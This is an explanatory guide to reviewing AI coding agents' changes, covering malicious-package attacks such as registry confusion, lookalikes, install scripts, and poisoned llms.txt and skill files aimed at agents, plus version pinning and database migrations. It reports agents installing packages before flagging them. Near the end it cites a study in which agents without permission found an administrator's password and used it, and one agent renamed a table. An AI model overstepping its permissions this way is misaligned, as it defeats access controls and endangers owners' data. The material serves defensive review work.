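Agents were much better at spotting bad package names than bad package sources. In the third trap, the project needs an internal package from a company registry, so its instructions add that registry to those searched by the installer, pip. The same registry offers version 99.0.0 of pytest, a popular testing tool. Pip takes the highest version it finds, so the project gets the attacker's pytest even though the manifest names the right package. A reviewer has to check where packages come from as well as what they are called. The registry addresses are in files such as `.npmrc` and `pip.conf`, and in options such as `--extra-index-url`.

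Knowing which model wrote the change offers little reassurance, because the same model behaved differently in different coding tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the outside registry in all ten runs with Copilot's command-line tool but in none of ten with Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.8 refused a similar registry on the local machine in all ten runs with Claude Code but in 9 of 30 with Copilot.

In the tests of lookalike names, agents tried to install the wrong package in 91 of 1,080 runs. In 68 of those, the agent noticed and reported the problem, but only after issuing the install command. The harm may therefore have already happened by the time a reviewer reads a warning in the pull request's description.

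### Publishers and publication dates

A package with a single new publisher, few downloads and a first release last week needs a good explanation. A long history is better evidence, but attackers can exploit that too. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that on 17 February 2026 someone used a stolen publishing token to release a new version of Cline, an established coding assistant, that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The version was available for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw isn't malware, so the damage was small, but the attacker could have installed anything. Checking Cline's name, age and publisher would not have revealed the problem.

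Some packages come with a provenance attestation, a signed record of the repository and build that produced them. npm's trusted publishing system can create one, and it replaces stored tokens with short-lived credentials. If a package has always had attestations and a new version lacks one, the reviewer should find out why. But an attestation doesn't show that the code is safe, and the publishing system itself can have flaws. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports one that affected packages with 10 million downloads.

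The source repository linked from a package's page is weaker evidence, because the publisher chooses the link and can point it at somebody else's project. To see what a package contains, the reviewer can run `npm pack NAME@VERSION` to download the archive without installing it, then read the files inside.

### Code that runs on installation

An npm package can define a `preinstall`, `install` or `postinstall` script, which npm runs during installation with the permissions of whoever started the install. The altered Cline release needed only a one-line script of this kind. Python packages installed from source can do the same through `setup.py`.

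A review comes too late to stop these scripts, because the agent had already installed the PDF package when it opened the pull request. The automation service then installed the package again to test the pull request, this time with the `write-all` token. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *package security problems for ai agents* that the attack is old but can go unnoticed for longer when nobody is watching what the agent installs.

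If the reviewer finds a malicious script, the developer has to treat the machine as compromised and replace every credential the script could have read, including those in the automation service.

A package without an installation script can still be dangerous. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes 19 lookalike npm packages that ran malicious code when a program imported them. They stole cryptocurrency keys within seconds but, except in automation services, waited 48 to 96 hours before searching more deeply for passwords. A short trial on a developer's machine would therefore have shown only part of what they did.

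### Whether the project needs the package

Installing a package also installs the packages it depends on. Bagmar and Saraf cite an estimate by Zimmermann and colleagues that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Avoiding one dependency can therefore keep code from dozens of strangers out of the project.

The reviewer first looks for a package in the manifest that already does the job, then for a function built into the language or the browser. The shop's customers could print the order page to a PDF from their browsers, which would need no package. But if the bookkeeper needs the shop to store a fixed copy of every invoice, the server has to create the file, and writing a PDF generator from scratch would be slow and error-prone. The package is then justified, provided the other four answers are satisfactory. A package that replaces only ten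 lines of code usually isn't justified, especially since an agent can write and test them in a minute. Encryption and password handling are exceptions, because small mistakes there are dangerous and hard to see.

### Cases outside the laboratory

The clearest documented case of an agent adding real malware is from February 2026. Pezo (2026) reports in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* that a commit listing Claude Opus as co-author added the package @solana-launchpad/sdk to a cryptocurrency trading project. That package had useful functions and no malicious code, but it depended on @validate-sdk/v2, which stole passwords and keys from the machine. The co-author line shows that the agent took part, but not whether the agent or the developer chose the package.

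The attackers had deliberately kept the bait separate from the malware. When npm removed an earlier malicious package in October 2025, they published an identical one under a new name the same day and updated the bait to use it, so the bait kept its history and reputation. Pezo thinks the bait's detailed documentation was aimed at coding agents, which look for a package that fits the task exactly. A bot on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, had written in January that it used the same bait for a function it needed. Pezo's employer, ReversingLabs, sells package scanning, but the commit and the packages were public.

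A field experiment provides stronger evidence that agents made the installations themselves, although its packages were harmless. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes how researchers at an Israeli start-up searched 6,214 corporate websites for llms.txt files, which hold documentation for AI systems. Of the 8,265 files they found, 120 pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers claimed a handful of these names and published packages that contacted their server when run. Within an hour, the server was contacted by a machine at a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more companies followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, and these included Claude, Codex and an agent called Hermes. The agents had not invented the package names, which came from the companies'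 own documentation.

Two other reports are less certain because they are second-hand. Nesbitt writes that coding agents automatically installed a poisoned release of nx/debug, which stole SSH keys and API tokens. Churchill describes a near miss at the software firm Softjourn, where an agent recommended an invented package name that an attacker had registered. An engineer stopped when he saw that the package's repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads.

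Laboratory demonstrations differ from field cases because the researchers build both the attack and the agent's surroundings. The traps set by Bagmar and Saraf are one example. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes another, in which edited skill files led agents to favour an attacker's package during harmless tasks. The scanners the researchers tried had difficulty detecting the edits. Such tests show which attacks can work, but not how many projects have suffered one. The field cases don't show this either, because victims may never notice or report an infection.

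### Controls before installation

The most direct remedy is to ask the five questions before the agent installs anything. In a follow-up post, Nesbitt recommends that an agent needing a new dependency propose the lockfile change for review instead of installing the package and continuing. With npm, the command is `npm install NAME --package-lock-only --ignore-scripts`, which updates the two dependency files without installing the package. The agent then has to stop and wait, so the developer loses some of the benefit of leaving it to work alone.

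Four other controls can work without a person present.

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved registry, offering only vetted packages | Invented names, lookalikes and unknown sources | An approved package that later turns malicious | Someone has to run it and answer requests quickly |
| Disabled installation scripts | Code that runs during installation | Code that runs when the program loads the package | Packages that compile or download parts of themselves may fail and need exceptions |
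| Minimum package age, often one to three days | New malicious versions that others soon detect | Malware that stays undetected for longer | Urgent security fixes arrive late unless someone makes an exception |
| Isolated environment without valuable credentials | Theft from the developer's machine | Malware that goes on to run in the finished product | Setup work, and tests that need outside services may fail |

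The two main incidents of February 2026 show why one control isn't enough. Disabling install scripts or requiring packages to be at least a day old would have stopped the altered Cline release, which was on npm for only eight hours. Neither would have protected the trading project. Its malware ran when the program loaded it, and malicious versions had been available since October, so an age limit would only have selected an older malicious version. A registry of approved packages would have blocked it, provided that whoever approved the bait package also checked its dependencies. An isolated environment would have protected the developer's own files during development, but not the wallet keys that the finished trading program needed.

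Written instructions to the agent are easier to add than any of these controls but less dependable. In a test by Bagmar and Saraf, Codex never caught the hidden registry without security instructions. When prompts told it to check package names and sources, it caught the registry in up to 93% of runs, and more specific prompts worked better. The same prompts didn't help it catch a version with known vulnerabilities, because they didn't mention versions. Bagmar and Saraf recommend an automatic check before every installation that compares the package's name, source and version against fixed rules.

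These controls are harder to bypass when they are kept somewhere the agent can't change, such as a company registry or a network rule that blocks all other registries. If the shop puts `ignore-scripts=true` in its `.npmrc` file instead, an agent that runs into a failed installation can delete the line or override it in the next command.

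## Package versions and pinning

A package can pass all five questions and still have a published security flaw in the version the agent adds. The line in package.json that adds the PDF package also specifies a version, which the agent may have written from memory. A version is known-vulnerable if a security flaw in it was already public when the agent chose it, and stale if a newer release exists. Many stale versions have no known flaw, and the newest release sometimes has one.

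### Why agents choose old versions

A model's training data ends months before anyone uses the model, so it can't include the latest releases or recently published vulnerabilities. Tests don't make up for this gap, because a vulnerable version usually works as well in the project as a fixed one.

The training cutoff only partly explains why models choose old versions. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to name a version for each outside package. The median version was released 9 to 31 months before the training cutoff, depending on the model. Both ends of that range are approximate because the researchers got those models' cutoff dates by asking the models. They didn't have to do this for GPT-5.4, which had a gap of about 16 months.

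Between 72% and 91% of the flaws in these versions, depending on the model, were also public before the model's training data ended. The models probably choose older versions because a release from 2023 appears in far more tutorials and manifests than one from last month. When the models gave a version of `requests`, a popular Python package with more than 50 releases, they chose 2.31.0 in 75% of cases.

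Between 36.7% and 55.7% of the answers included at least one version with a known flaw. That range is too high an estimate for agents' pull requests, because the questions involved only packages with at least one flaw on record and the models couldn't look anything up. When a model named no version, the researchers assumed the latest one, so some of the vulnerable versions weren't the model's choice.

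### Known-vulnerable versions in pull requests

The best figures for real projects come from *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026). The study examined 117,062 dependency changes in AIDev's curated pull requests, 53,277 of them by agents and the rest by people. For every version that a pull request added or updated to, the study checked whether a flaw in it had been disclosed before the pull request was opened.

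| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Versions chosen | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of those with a safe version available | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Share of those that need a major upgrade | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerable dependency | 826 | 1,975 |
| Fixes minus known-vulnerable choices | −98 | +1,316 |

Most of the agents' 924 bad choices were avoidable, since a safe version existed for 86.58% of them, or about 800. If the agents had always chosen the safe version, about 124 bad choices would remain, or 0.33% of all their choices. The same calculation for people leaves about 110, or 0.27%, so the gap between the two groups would almost disappear. The agents' net effect would change from −98 to about +702.

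This assumes that the safe version works with the rest of the code, which is least certain when switching to it requires a major upgrade. A major upgrade changes the first number of the version, a sign that the package's developers may have removed or changed functions that other code relies on. Fixing the agents' vulnerable choices required a major upgrade almost three times as often as fixing people's did. If a package is new to the project, the best time to upgrade it is before the merge, when only the agent's code uses it.

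The comparison with people is weaker than it looks in the table. Singla and colleagues don't know whether the two groups had similar tasks, and they offer the human figures only as context. The human pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes each, compared with fewer than two for the agents. Some were probably large updates meant to fix vulnerable packages, which would explain much of the +1,316.

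Critical flaws made up 23.3% of the flaws in people's choices, compared with 12.0% in agents' choices. The number of critical flaws was nearly equal, 305 for people and 290 for agents, from a similar number of choices. The agents' additional flaws were of high and moderate severity. These counts don't show whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in a particular project, because the project may never call the vulnerable function.

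### Stale versions and registry lookups

*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) measured how often current agents declare stale versions. It used 60 tasks, ten for each of six package ecosystems, and each task asked for a feature without mentioning a package. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attempted every task three times. A run counted as stale if the version or range the agent declared excluded the latest release. Runs without the expected package didn't count.

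| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

Without GitHub Actions, the overall rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Rates differ between ecosystems mainly because of their tools. Commands such as `npm install` and `go get` can find the latest release, so the agent doesn't need to remember a version. GitHub Actions has no such command, and both agents wrote labels such as `actions/checkout@v4` from memory when the latest release was v7.0.1. For Maven, Opus usually checked the registry before writing the manifest, while DeepSeek did so in fewer than half its runs.

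YUL, the researchers' own tool, makes the lookup compulsory. The agent's harness runs YUL before each change to a manifest to compare every declared version with the registry. If a version is stale, YUL blocks the change and gives the agent the version to use. If the package doesn't exist, it blocks the change and prompts the agent for a real one. With YUL installed, 39 of 42 stale Opus runs and 52 of 54 stale DeepSeek runs ended on the latest release.

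The five failures had three causes. In two Opus runs, the version was in a part of the Rust manifest that YUL doesn't read. In a third, Opus kept an older release for compatibility. In two DeepSeek runs, the agent rejected YUL's message as a suspected prompt injection, reasoning in one that "v7 doesn't exist". The suspicion was understandable because OpenCode delivered the message as an ordinary tool error, with no sign of who had written it. Claude Code labels such messages as coming from a hook and includes an instruction to treat them as the user's, and Opus never objected to them.

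An agent's own lookup can also fail. DeepSeek twice consulted a Maven search service whose index was out of date. In another run, it found that the latest release of a database driver was 26.7.0 but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability". Some old versions are correct, such as a Kotlin release that still supports an old Java platform, so a reviewer who finds a stale version should ask why it was chosen before requesting an update. Sharma and colleagues didn't check whether the stale versions had known flaws, so their rates measure missed updates rather than vulnerabilities.

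### Asking for the latest version in the prompt

OpenSSF (2025), an industry foundation for open-source security, publishes sample instructions that tell coding assistants to "prefer the latest stable release". Sharma and colleagues call this weak because a prompt can't enforce anything, but they didn't test it.

In the closest test, Wang and colleagues told ten models to avoid versions with known flaws. The share of answers containing a vulnerable version fell by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. When the prompt instead included a list of safe versions, the share dropped to between 10.9% and 27.6%, depending on the model. The models couldn't consult a registry, so they had no reliable way to follow the first instruction. An agent with a terminal does have a way, and a more useful instruction for it names the action, for example "add packages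 with `npm install` and never type a version from memory".

The reviewer still has to check the result. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* recommends running an audit tool on every dependency list that an AI writes and blocking the merge if the tool finds a known flaw. For the shop, the command is `npm audit --package-lock-only`. It installs nothing, and because it reads the lockfile, it also covers the packages that the PDF package needs. An audit compares versions with published reports, so it can't detect a flaw or a malicious release that nobody has reported.

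### A rule for choosing between old and new releases

Always taking the newest release is also risky. In September 2025, an attacker stole an npm maintainer's login and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. Together, the packages had more than 2 billion downloads a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* says the malicious versions were available for roughly two hours. During that time, a project that declared an older, harmless version of chalk would have counted as stale under YUL's definition, which would have directed the agent to install the malicious version. OpenSSF's advice has the same weakness.

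Waiting a few days before adopting a new release avoids most attacks of this kind. GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, and says a delay could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. Since July 2026, its update service Dependabot has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it. Dependabot still proposes security updates immediately (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026).

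The same approach works for reviewing an agent's choice. The project takes the newest release that is at least three days old and has no known flaw. If a published advisory says that only a more recent release fixes a flaw, the project takes that release without waiting. Suppose the shop's PDF package has these releases:

| Release | Age | Known flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2.0 (the agent's choice) | 14 months | One, fixed in 5.1.0 |
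| 5.1.0 | 5 weeks | None |
| 5.2.0 | 1 day | None |

The rule selects 5.1.0. If an advisory appears tomorrow for a flaw in 5.1.0 that 5.2.0 fixes, the shop should move to 5.2.0 at once. The reviewer can first check the changes with `npm diff --diff=NAME@5.1.0 --diff=NAME@5.2.0`. The advisory should come from an independent database such as GitHub's, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent security fix in the release notes. If every release has a known flaw, the developer has to decide whether the flaw affects the shop and, if it does, find another package.

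The three-day default is a compromise. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had chosen a delay before it became the default. Seven days was the most common setting, but according to the paper, the data don't show that either three or seven days is best. A few projects exempted certain packages, such as encryption libraries that need fixes quickly.

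A delay can also fail without anyone noticing. One project in the study had written `default` instead of `default-days`, so its setting delayed nothing. In two others, a setting that Dependabot didn't yet support stopped Dependabot from running. Dependabot's delay covers only its own pull requests. An agent that runs `npm install` gets the newest release immediately, unless the package manager has its own minimum package age.

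### Version ranges and lockfiles

A project that starts with a good version of a package may later install a different one. In `package.json`, the entry `^5.1.0` allows any later release that begins with 5, but `npm ci` installs exactly the version in the lockfile. If a project has no lockfile, or a script installs a package without naming a version, the installed code can change after the review.

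Reviewing a script can't reveal malicious code that an attacker publishes in an unpinned dependency after the review. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports a demonstration by the security firm SafeDep in which a harmless Python script listed a dependency without a version. The package was harmless or didn't exist yet when someone reviewed the script, but an attacker could later publish a malicious version, which the tool `uv` would download the next time anyone ran the script.

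Pinning prevents this by naming one exact version. It conflicts with part of YUL's definition, which accepts an open range such as `requests>=2.31.0` because the range allows the latest release. That release could contain a security fix or malicious code, and a pin blocks both. If the manifest gives a range and the lockfile gives an exact version, the project can take an update after someone has reviewed it.

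### Labels that can point to different code

The `v4` in `actions/checkout@v4` is a tag, a name that the action's owners attach to one commit in their repository. They often move it to another commit so that `v4` always refers to the latest 4.x release. Anyone who gains control of the repository can move it too.

The compromise of tj-actions/changed-files in March 2025 reached many projects because the attackers redirected the action's existing tags to malicious code. The projects' own files didn't change, so their maintainers had no diff to review. A workflow that named the old commit by its hash would have kept running the old code.

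A commit hash is a 40-character fingerprint calculated from the commit's contents and history, so nobody can make it point to different code. OWASP and OpenSSF both recommend using one in place of a tag. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, YUL's messages led the agents to make this change, shown here with a shortened hash:

```diff
-      - uses: actions/checkout@v4
+      - uses: actions/checkout@3d3c42e...  # v7.0.1
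```

The comment shows people which release the hash belongs to, but GitHub ignores it, so an agent could write a correct-looking comment beside the wrong hash. The reviewer can compare the full hash with the output of `gh api repos/actions/checkout/commits/v7.0.1 --jq .sha`, which gives the commit the tag currently points to. This comparison also catches a hash that exists only in somebody's fork of the action, which GitHub may accept.

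This edit also skips from version 4 to version 7, which could break the workflow. If the reviewer only wants to keep the workflow from following a moving tag, it can use the hash of the current `v4` release, and the upgrade can wait for another pull request.

Tags for container images work the same way. `FROM node:24` may fetch a different base image next week, while adding the image's digest, a fingerprint of its contents, fixes it:

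```dockerfile
FROM node:24@sha256:<digest>
```

The command `docker buildx imagetools inspect node:24` shows the image's current digest. Pinning the image and the actions still leaves some code unpinned. The shop's Dockerfile installs whatever version of the fonts is current, and a pinned action can download other code or call a second action by its tag. If an action handles credentials, the reviewer should check its code for these downloads and calls.

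Supply-chain problems made up 82.3% of the security smells in Sakib and colleagues' study, mainly because of movable labels and unpinned installs. It makes sense to start by pinning third-party actions in jobs that have secrets or write access. A movable tag in a job that only checks spelling with a read-only token can be fixed later.

### Keeping pinned code up to date

Pinned code gets no fixes until someone updates the pin. A workflow pinned to an old commit is safe from a moved tag but keeps every flaw in that commit, and a container pinned to a digest keeps the flaws in its operating system packages. Projects often fall behind on updates, and Sharma and colleagues cite an industry report in which the median dependency of production services was 278 days behind its latest major version.

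Update services reduce this work but don't remove it. Dependabot can propose new versions of packages, actions and container images as pull requests that someone can read and test. Tanaka and colleagues cite a study by Mirhosseini and Parnin in which projects with automated update requests updated 1.6 times as often as others but merged only about a third of the requests.

The shop should therefore decide who will handle a pin's updates before adding it. It should also run `npm audit` on a schedule, because a version with no known flaw at merge may have one a month later. Its alerts should cover pinned actions and container images as well as packages, since the shop can use the exception for urgent fixes only if someone knows a fix exists.

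## Reading a schema migration before merge

Another pull request can fix an outdated pin, but it can't restore data that a migration has deleted. In the invoice pull request's migration, the two lines that matter most are these:

```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices ADD COLUMN number text;
ALTER TABLE invoices DROP COLUMN reference;
```

On the live database, the second line deletes the reference of every invoice the shop has ever sent.

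### How a migration tool works

A migration tool applies a folder of scripts in a fixed order, usually set by a number or timestamp at the start of each file name. It keeps a table in the database that lists the scripts already applied there. Each time the tool runs, it applies the scripts that are not in the table, in order, and records each one. The developer's machine, the automation service and the live system each have a separate database with its own table, so the same folder can bring all of them to the same structure.

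Many tools also write the scripts. In the shop's project, a schema file describes the tables that the application expects. When the agent edits this file, the tool compares it with the previous structure and generates the SQL needed to convert the old structure to the new one. The tool saves this script in the folder, and no database changes until the script is applied.

Some commands both generate a migration script and apply it. In Prisma, a database toolkit for JavaScript, `prisma migrate dev` immediately applies the script it generates to the development database, unless the developer adds `--create-only`. Django, a Python web framework, generates the script with `makemigrations` and applies it with `migrate`.

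The automation service usually applies all the migration scripts to an empty database, which tests their order but not their effect on existing data.

### Statements that do harm

| Change | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped column | `ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone;` | Deletes every phone number and breaks code that still reads the column |
| Renamed column | `ALTER TABLE customers RENAME COLUMN phone TO mobile;` | Keeps the data but breaks code that uses the old name |
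| Narrowed type | `ALTER TABLE payments ALTER COLUMN amount TYPE integer;` | Rounds 19.99 to 20 |
| Table lock | `CREATE INDEX ON orders (email);` | Stops the shop from adding or changing orders until the index is complete |
| Update without a filter | `UPDATE orders SET status = 'shipped';` | Marks every order as shipped |
| Cascade delete | `ALTER TABLE invoices ADD FOREIGN KEY (customer_id) REFERENCES customers ON DELETE CASCADE;` | Deletes a customer's invoices whenever someone deletes the customer |
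| Changed grant or row policy | `GRANT SELECT ON invoices TO anon;` | Lets visitors query the invoices without logging in, unless row-level security stops them |
| Edit to a script that has already run | `DEFAULT 0` becomes `DEFAULT 10` in an old script | Changes new databases but not the live one |

Dropping or renaming a column can break the application even when nobody needs the old data, because its old and new versions often run side by side during a deployment. Strong Migrations, a Ruby on Rails add-on that checks migrations, recommends dropping a column in two releases, the first to make the application ignore the column and the second to remove it. For a rename, the developer creates a new column, has the application write to both, copies the old values across, switches reads to the new column and then drops the old one.

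In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small language models direct access to test databases and recorded the damage. In one run, an agent that had to raise the totals of some orders renamed the orders table to `orders_old` and never changed it back. Every row survived, but an application looking for `orders` would not have found the table.

PostgreSQL rounds decimals without warning when a column's type changes to integer, but it raises an error if a text column is shortened and a value no longer fits. An agent can clear that error by adding a conversion such as `USING left(name, 20)`, which cuts longer names to 20 characters. A reviewer should treat any `USING` clause in a type change as an edit to the data.

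Cascades can also make an ordinary deletion much larger than it looks. A migration that deletes customers who haven't logged in for years will delete their invoices too if an older migration set up the cascade. The diff shows only the `DELETE`, so the reviewer has to look up which tables refer to `customers`. In PostgreSQL's command-line program, `\d customers` lists them along with their delete rules.

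Even a schema change that takes a millisecond can stop the application. Most forms of `ALTER TABLE` need a lock that blocks all other use of the table. If a long report is reading the `orders` table, the `ALTER` waits for it to finish, and every later query on the table waits behind the `ALTER`. A lock timeout makes the migration give up and try again later. Strong Migrations calls a short timeout "extremely important" and uses ten seconds in its sample settings.

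For a changed grant or policy, the reviewer can repeat the two-account test on a database that has the new migration.

Editing a script that has already run is easy to miss because the tests pass. The live database has recorded the script as applied, so the tool skips it there, while each new test database gets the edited version. The tests then check a structure that the live system doesn't have. Prisma and Flyway store a checksum of each script and can detect the mismatch, but Django and Rails record only which scripts have run. This command lists every existing migration that the branch has changed, renamed or deleted:

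```
git diff --diff-filter=a --name-status main...invoice-pdf -- db/migrations
```

It should print nothing. Corrections belong in a new script.

### Renames that become deletions

The two lines in the invoice migration may be there because the agent renamed the field `reference` to `number` in the schema file. Neither the old schema nor the new one shows that these are the same column, so Prisma generates a migration that drops `reference` and adds `number`. Django prompts the developer to confirm a rename, but if the agent runs `makemigrations --noinput`, Django skips the prompt and generates a removal and an addition.

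The reviewer therefore asks whether `number` replaces `reference`. If it does, one statement keeps the values:

```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices RENAME COLUMN reference TO number;
```

The shop should keep both columns if the two are different, for example because customers still quote old references when they pay by bank transfer. The PDF feature doesn't depend on the deletion, so it can wait for a later pull request in any case.

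Many migration tools let developers write a "down" script that reverses the "up" script. For the dropped column, the pair looks like this:

```sql
-- up
ALTER TABLE invoices DROP COLUMN reference;

-- down
ALTER TABLE invoices ADD COLUMN reference text;
```

Running both scripts restores the column but leaves it empty. A test that compares the structure before and after will still pass. Down scripts can also delete data. If the shop adds a delivery-note column and reverses the migration a week later, it loses every note that customers wrote in between. Strong Migrations doesn't check down scripts unless the project sets `check_down = true`, so they may need a closer reading than the up scripts.

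### Migrations that fail midway

A transaction is a group of statements that a database applies completely or not at all. Databases differ in whether a transaction covers changes to the database's structure. Kaya and colleagues opened a transaction, dropped the orders table and rolled the transaction back. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table. MySQL and MariaDB had already made the deletion permanent, because they commit any open transaction before a structural change.

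| Database | After a failed migration inside a transaction |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | Undoes nearly all structural changes, though a few commands, such as `CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY`, can't run in a transaction |
| SQLite | Undoes structural changes |
| SQL Server | Undoes most structural changes |
| MySQL and MariaDB | Keep the structural changes that had finished |
| Oracle | Keeps the structural changes that had finished |

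Suppose a script on MySQL adds a column and then fails on its second statement. The column stays, but the migration tool hasn't recorded the script as complete. Running the script again fails because the column already exists, so someone has to work out which statements ran and finish or undo them by hand. Putting each structural change in its own script is therefore safer on MySQL, MariaDB and Oracle.

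PostgreSQL can undo a failed migration only if the migration tool or script opens a transaction. In one of the scripted mistakes that Kaya and colleagues tested, a migration failed midway and lost protected rows on all four databases, including PostgreSQL. The statements presumably ran outside a transaction. A reviewer should check the migration tool's transaction setting and any line in the script that turns transactions off.

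### A required currency column on 50 million orders

Transactions have a cost on a large table, because PostgreSQL holds each lock until the transaction ends. Suppose the shop has grown to 50 million orders, some in euros and some in pounds. So far, the country of an order has implied its currency. A developer now asks the agent to make the currency a required column, and the agent writes one line:

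```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN currency text NOT NULL;
```

This succeeds on an empty test table. On the live table, PostgreSQL rejects it because the existing orders would have no currency. An agent that sees the error might try this instead:

```sql
BEGIN;
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN currency text;
UPDATE orders SET currency = CASE country
  WHEN 'GB' THEN 'GBP'
  WHEN 'DE' THEN 'EUR'
  WHEN 'FR' THEN 'EUR' END;
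ALTER TABLE orders ALTER COLUMN currency SET NOT NULL;
COMMIT;
```

The result is correct if the shop sells only to these three countries. But the first `ALTER` takes a lock that blocks reads and writes, and PostgreSQL holds it until `COMMIT`. Nobody can place or view an order while the database updates 50 million rows.

A one-line version, `ADD COLUMN currency text NOT NULL DEFAULT 'EUR'`, is much faster. Since version 11, PostgreSQL has been able to add a column with a constant default almost instantly, without rewriting the table. In this shop, though, that line would label every pound order as a euro order, and any new code that didn't set the currency would silently record euros too. It would be a good choice if every order were in euros.

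The staged version splits the work into steps that each leave the shop running.

**Add.** The new column can be empty at first, so the existing program continues to work:

```sql
SET lock_timeout = '10s';
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN currency text;
```

The developer then deploys a version of the program that sets the currency on every new order. Otherwise, customers would keep creating orders with no currency during the next step.

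**Backfill.** A small program fills in the old orders 10,000 at a time, with a separate transaction for each batch:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET currency = CASE country
  WHEN 'GB' THEN 'GBP'
  WHEN 'DE' THEN 'EUR'
  WHEN 'FR' THEN 'EUR' END
WHERE id BETWEEN 1 AND 10000 AND currency IS NULL;
```

The program then moves to orders 10,001 to 20,000, and so on. If the order numbers have no gaps, 50 million orders need 5,000 batches, which take 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes, at half a second each. The shop stays open because each batch locks only its own rows for half a second. Strong Migrations uses the same batch size in its example and pauses for a hundredth of a second after each batch, which would add 50 seconds here. A busy database may need longer pauses, and a half-second pause would double the total to about 83 minutes.

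The condition `currency IS NULL` lets the program restart after an interruption and keeps it from overwriting values that the new version of the shop has already written. The `CASE` expression deliberately has no `ELSE 'EUR'`, because that default could assign the wrong currency to an order from an unexpected country. Without it, the order's currency stays `NULL`, so the next step will find the order.

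**Validate.** The next two statements must run in separate transactions:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ADD CONSTRAINT orders_currency_set
  CHECK (currency IS NOT NULL) NOT VALID;

ALTER TABLE orders VALIDATE CONSTRAINT orders_currency_set;
```

The first statement adds a rule without checking the existing orders. It needs only a brief lock, but *How to add a CHECK constraint without downtime* still recommends a low lock timeout and retries on a busy system. The second statement checks every order while reads and writes continue. *Safe NOT NULL Migrations on PostgreSQL*, a guide from the makers of the migration tool Atlas, points out that if both statements ran in one transaction, the check would run while the first statement's lock was still held.

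If an order still has no currency, the validation fails without changing any data, and the developer can correct the order and try again. The backfill should come before the `NOT VALID` rule is added. The rule ignores old rows only until something updates them, so adding it first would stop staff from marking an old order with no currency as shipped.

**Enforce.** The column can now become required:

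```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ALTER COLUMN currency SET NOT NULL;
ALTER TABLE orders DROP CONSTRAINT orders_currency_set;
```

PostgreSQL 12 and later use the validated rule as proof that no currency is missing, so they don't scan the table again. In PostgreSQL 18, the developer can instead add a `NOT NULL` constraint as `NOT VALID` and then validate it, which replaces the temporary rule and makes the last step unnecessary.

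The staged version takes several deployments, and no single transaction covers it. A failure can leave the database between two steps, but the application works in each of those states, so the repair isn't urgent. On a table of 5,000 orders, the agent's single transaction would probably finish in under a second and would be the better choice. Strong Migrations likewise says that smaller projects probably don't need its checks, since changes that are unsafe on a large table can be harmless on a small one with little traffic.

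### The lack of measurements on agents

Very little published research seems to measure how often agents write dangerous migrations. Many papers with "migration" in the title concern a different task. For instance, *A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (2026) uses language models to move database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL.

The closest measurement comes from Kaya and colleagues, whose tasks included adding a required currency field to an orders table. It doesn't show how safely agents write migrations, because the models ran statements directly on a database instead of writing scripts for review. The test data was also too small for a long lock to be a problem. The four main models had only 8 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models are thought to have. Most notably, in 18 of 288 runs of the currency task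 with restricted rights, an agent that wasn't allowed to change the table found an administrator's password in the data and used it to make the change.

Another task tested whether the models could limit an update to the right rows by asking them to raise the totals of orders from Turkish customers by 10%. In 12 of 324 runs without permission limits (3.7%), protected rows were permanently lost or altered in ways the task didn't call for. One of the 12 was the run that renamed the table. The rate for a current commercial agent could be very different, and in a pull request a reviewer could have read the update before it ran.

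### Reading the SQL

Migrations written in Python or Ruby don't show the SQL that the database will run. With Django, `python manage.py sqlmigrate shop 0042` prints the SQL for migration 0042 of the `shop` application. With Alembic, `alembic upgrade head --sql` prints it for all migrations up to the latest. Prisma generates migrations as SQL files, so reviewers can read the SQL in the pull request.

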